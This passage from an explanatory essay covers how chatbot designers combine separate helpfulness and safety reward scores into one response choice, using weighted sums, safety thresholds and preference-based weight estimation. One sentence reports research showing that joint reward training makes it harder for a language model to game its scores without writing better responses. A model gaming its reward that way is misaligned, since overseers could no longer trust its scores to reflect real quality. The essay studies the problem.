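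Caution is less helpful with the Pell Grant information, which was worth −1 to the richer students and 20 to the poorer ones. A cautious system leaves it out because its worst value, −1, is below the 0 assigned to leaving it out. But we could just as well assign 0 to including it. Leaving it out would then be worth 1 to the richer students and −20 to the poorer ones, so the cautious system would include it. We can't tell from comparisons between these two responses which zero point is right.

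A follower of Sen would say the company should never have mixed the answers to two different questions. Hausman's engineer would also object to the combined data, because each annotator ranked the responses by only one consideration. The engineer would ask the same annotators to compare some of the responses with both considerations in mind.

### One response in the end

A chatbot with several scores still has to send one response. Suppose it has written four, and two reward models have scored them from 0 to 10:

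| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 9 |
| D | 5 | 6 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways to combine such scores. The simplest is a weighted sum. With equal weights, B wins by 13 points to A's 12. If helpfulness counts double, A wins by 21 to 19. The guide warns that helpfulness can outweigh safety in this way. It also suggests setting a minimum safety score and choosing the most helpful response that meets it. With a minimum of 5, that would be B. If safety always came first and helpfulness only broke ties, the system would send C.

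The system could also follow Sen's account of rational choice and reject some responses without ranking the rest. B beats D on both scores, so the system rejects D. None of the other three beats another on both scores, so the system needs another rule, or a coin toss, to pick one.

Engineers use several of these methods. In *SaFeR-VLM* (2025), a response must pass a safety check before the system scores it by a weighted sum of qualities such as accuracy and logical coherence. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares adding up weighted criteria with giving a language model the whole list and asking it for one overall score. A fixed set of weights may be good enough, since in *RUBAS* (2026) letting a model choose new weights for each task made little difference, and the fixed weights did slightly better on safety.

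Keeping the separate scores can also make the final choice more accurate. The reward model in *Pragma-VL* (2026) gives a response separate scores for helpfulness and safety, plus a combined score that depends on the user's question. This model predicted preferences better than one with only a single score. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports that training both kinds of score together makes it harder for a language model to get high scores without writing better responses, at least on unfamiliar prompts. But poor separate scores limit the whole system's performance.

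An engineer can estimate the weights from overall choices, but not from separate answers about helpfulness and safety. If Nora finds A and B equally good, 3 extra points of helpfulness are worth as much to her as 4 points of safety. The overall choices that Hausman's engineer collects are therefore useful to Sen's engineer too, unless he thinks the company or the public should decide how much safety counts.

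With both kinds of data, he can even learn something about Nora's motives. Suppose she also compares A with a response E, which scores 1 for helpfulness and 5 for safety. If she adds up the two scores and gives safety a weight of *w*, her choices have these implications:

- She chooses B over C, so 6 + 7*w* > 2 + 9*w*, and *w* must be below 2.
- She chooses E over A, so 1 + 5*w* > 9 + 3*w*, and *w* must be above 4.

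No weight fits both choices, but a rule against any response with a safety score below 5 fits them. If the scores match how she sees the responses and she hasn't made a mistake, she isn't just trading safety against helpfulness at a fixed rate. An engineer who knew only that she chose B over C and E over A could not have learned this, because the ranking B ≻ C ≻ E ≻ A fits those choices.
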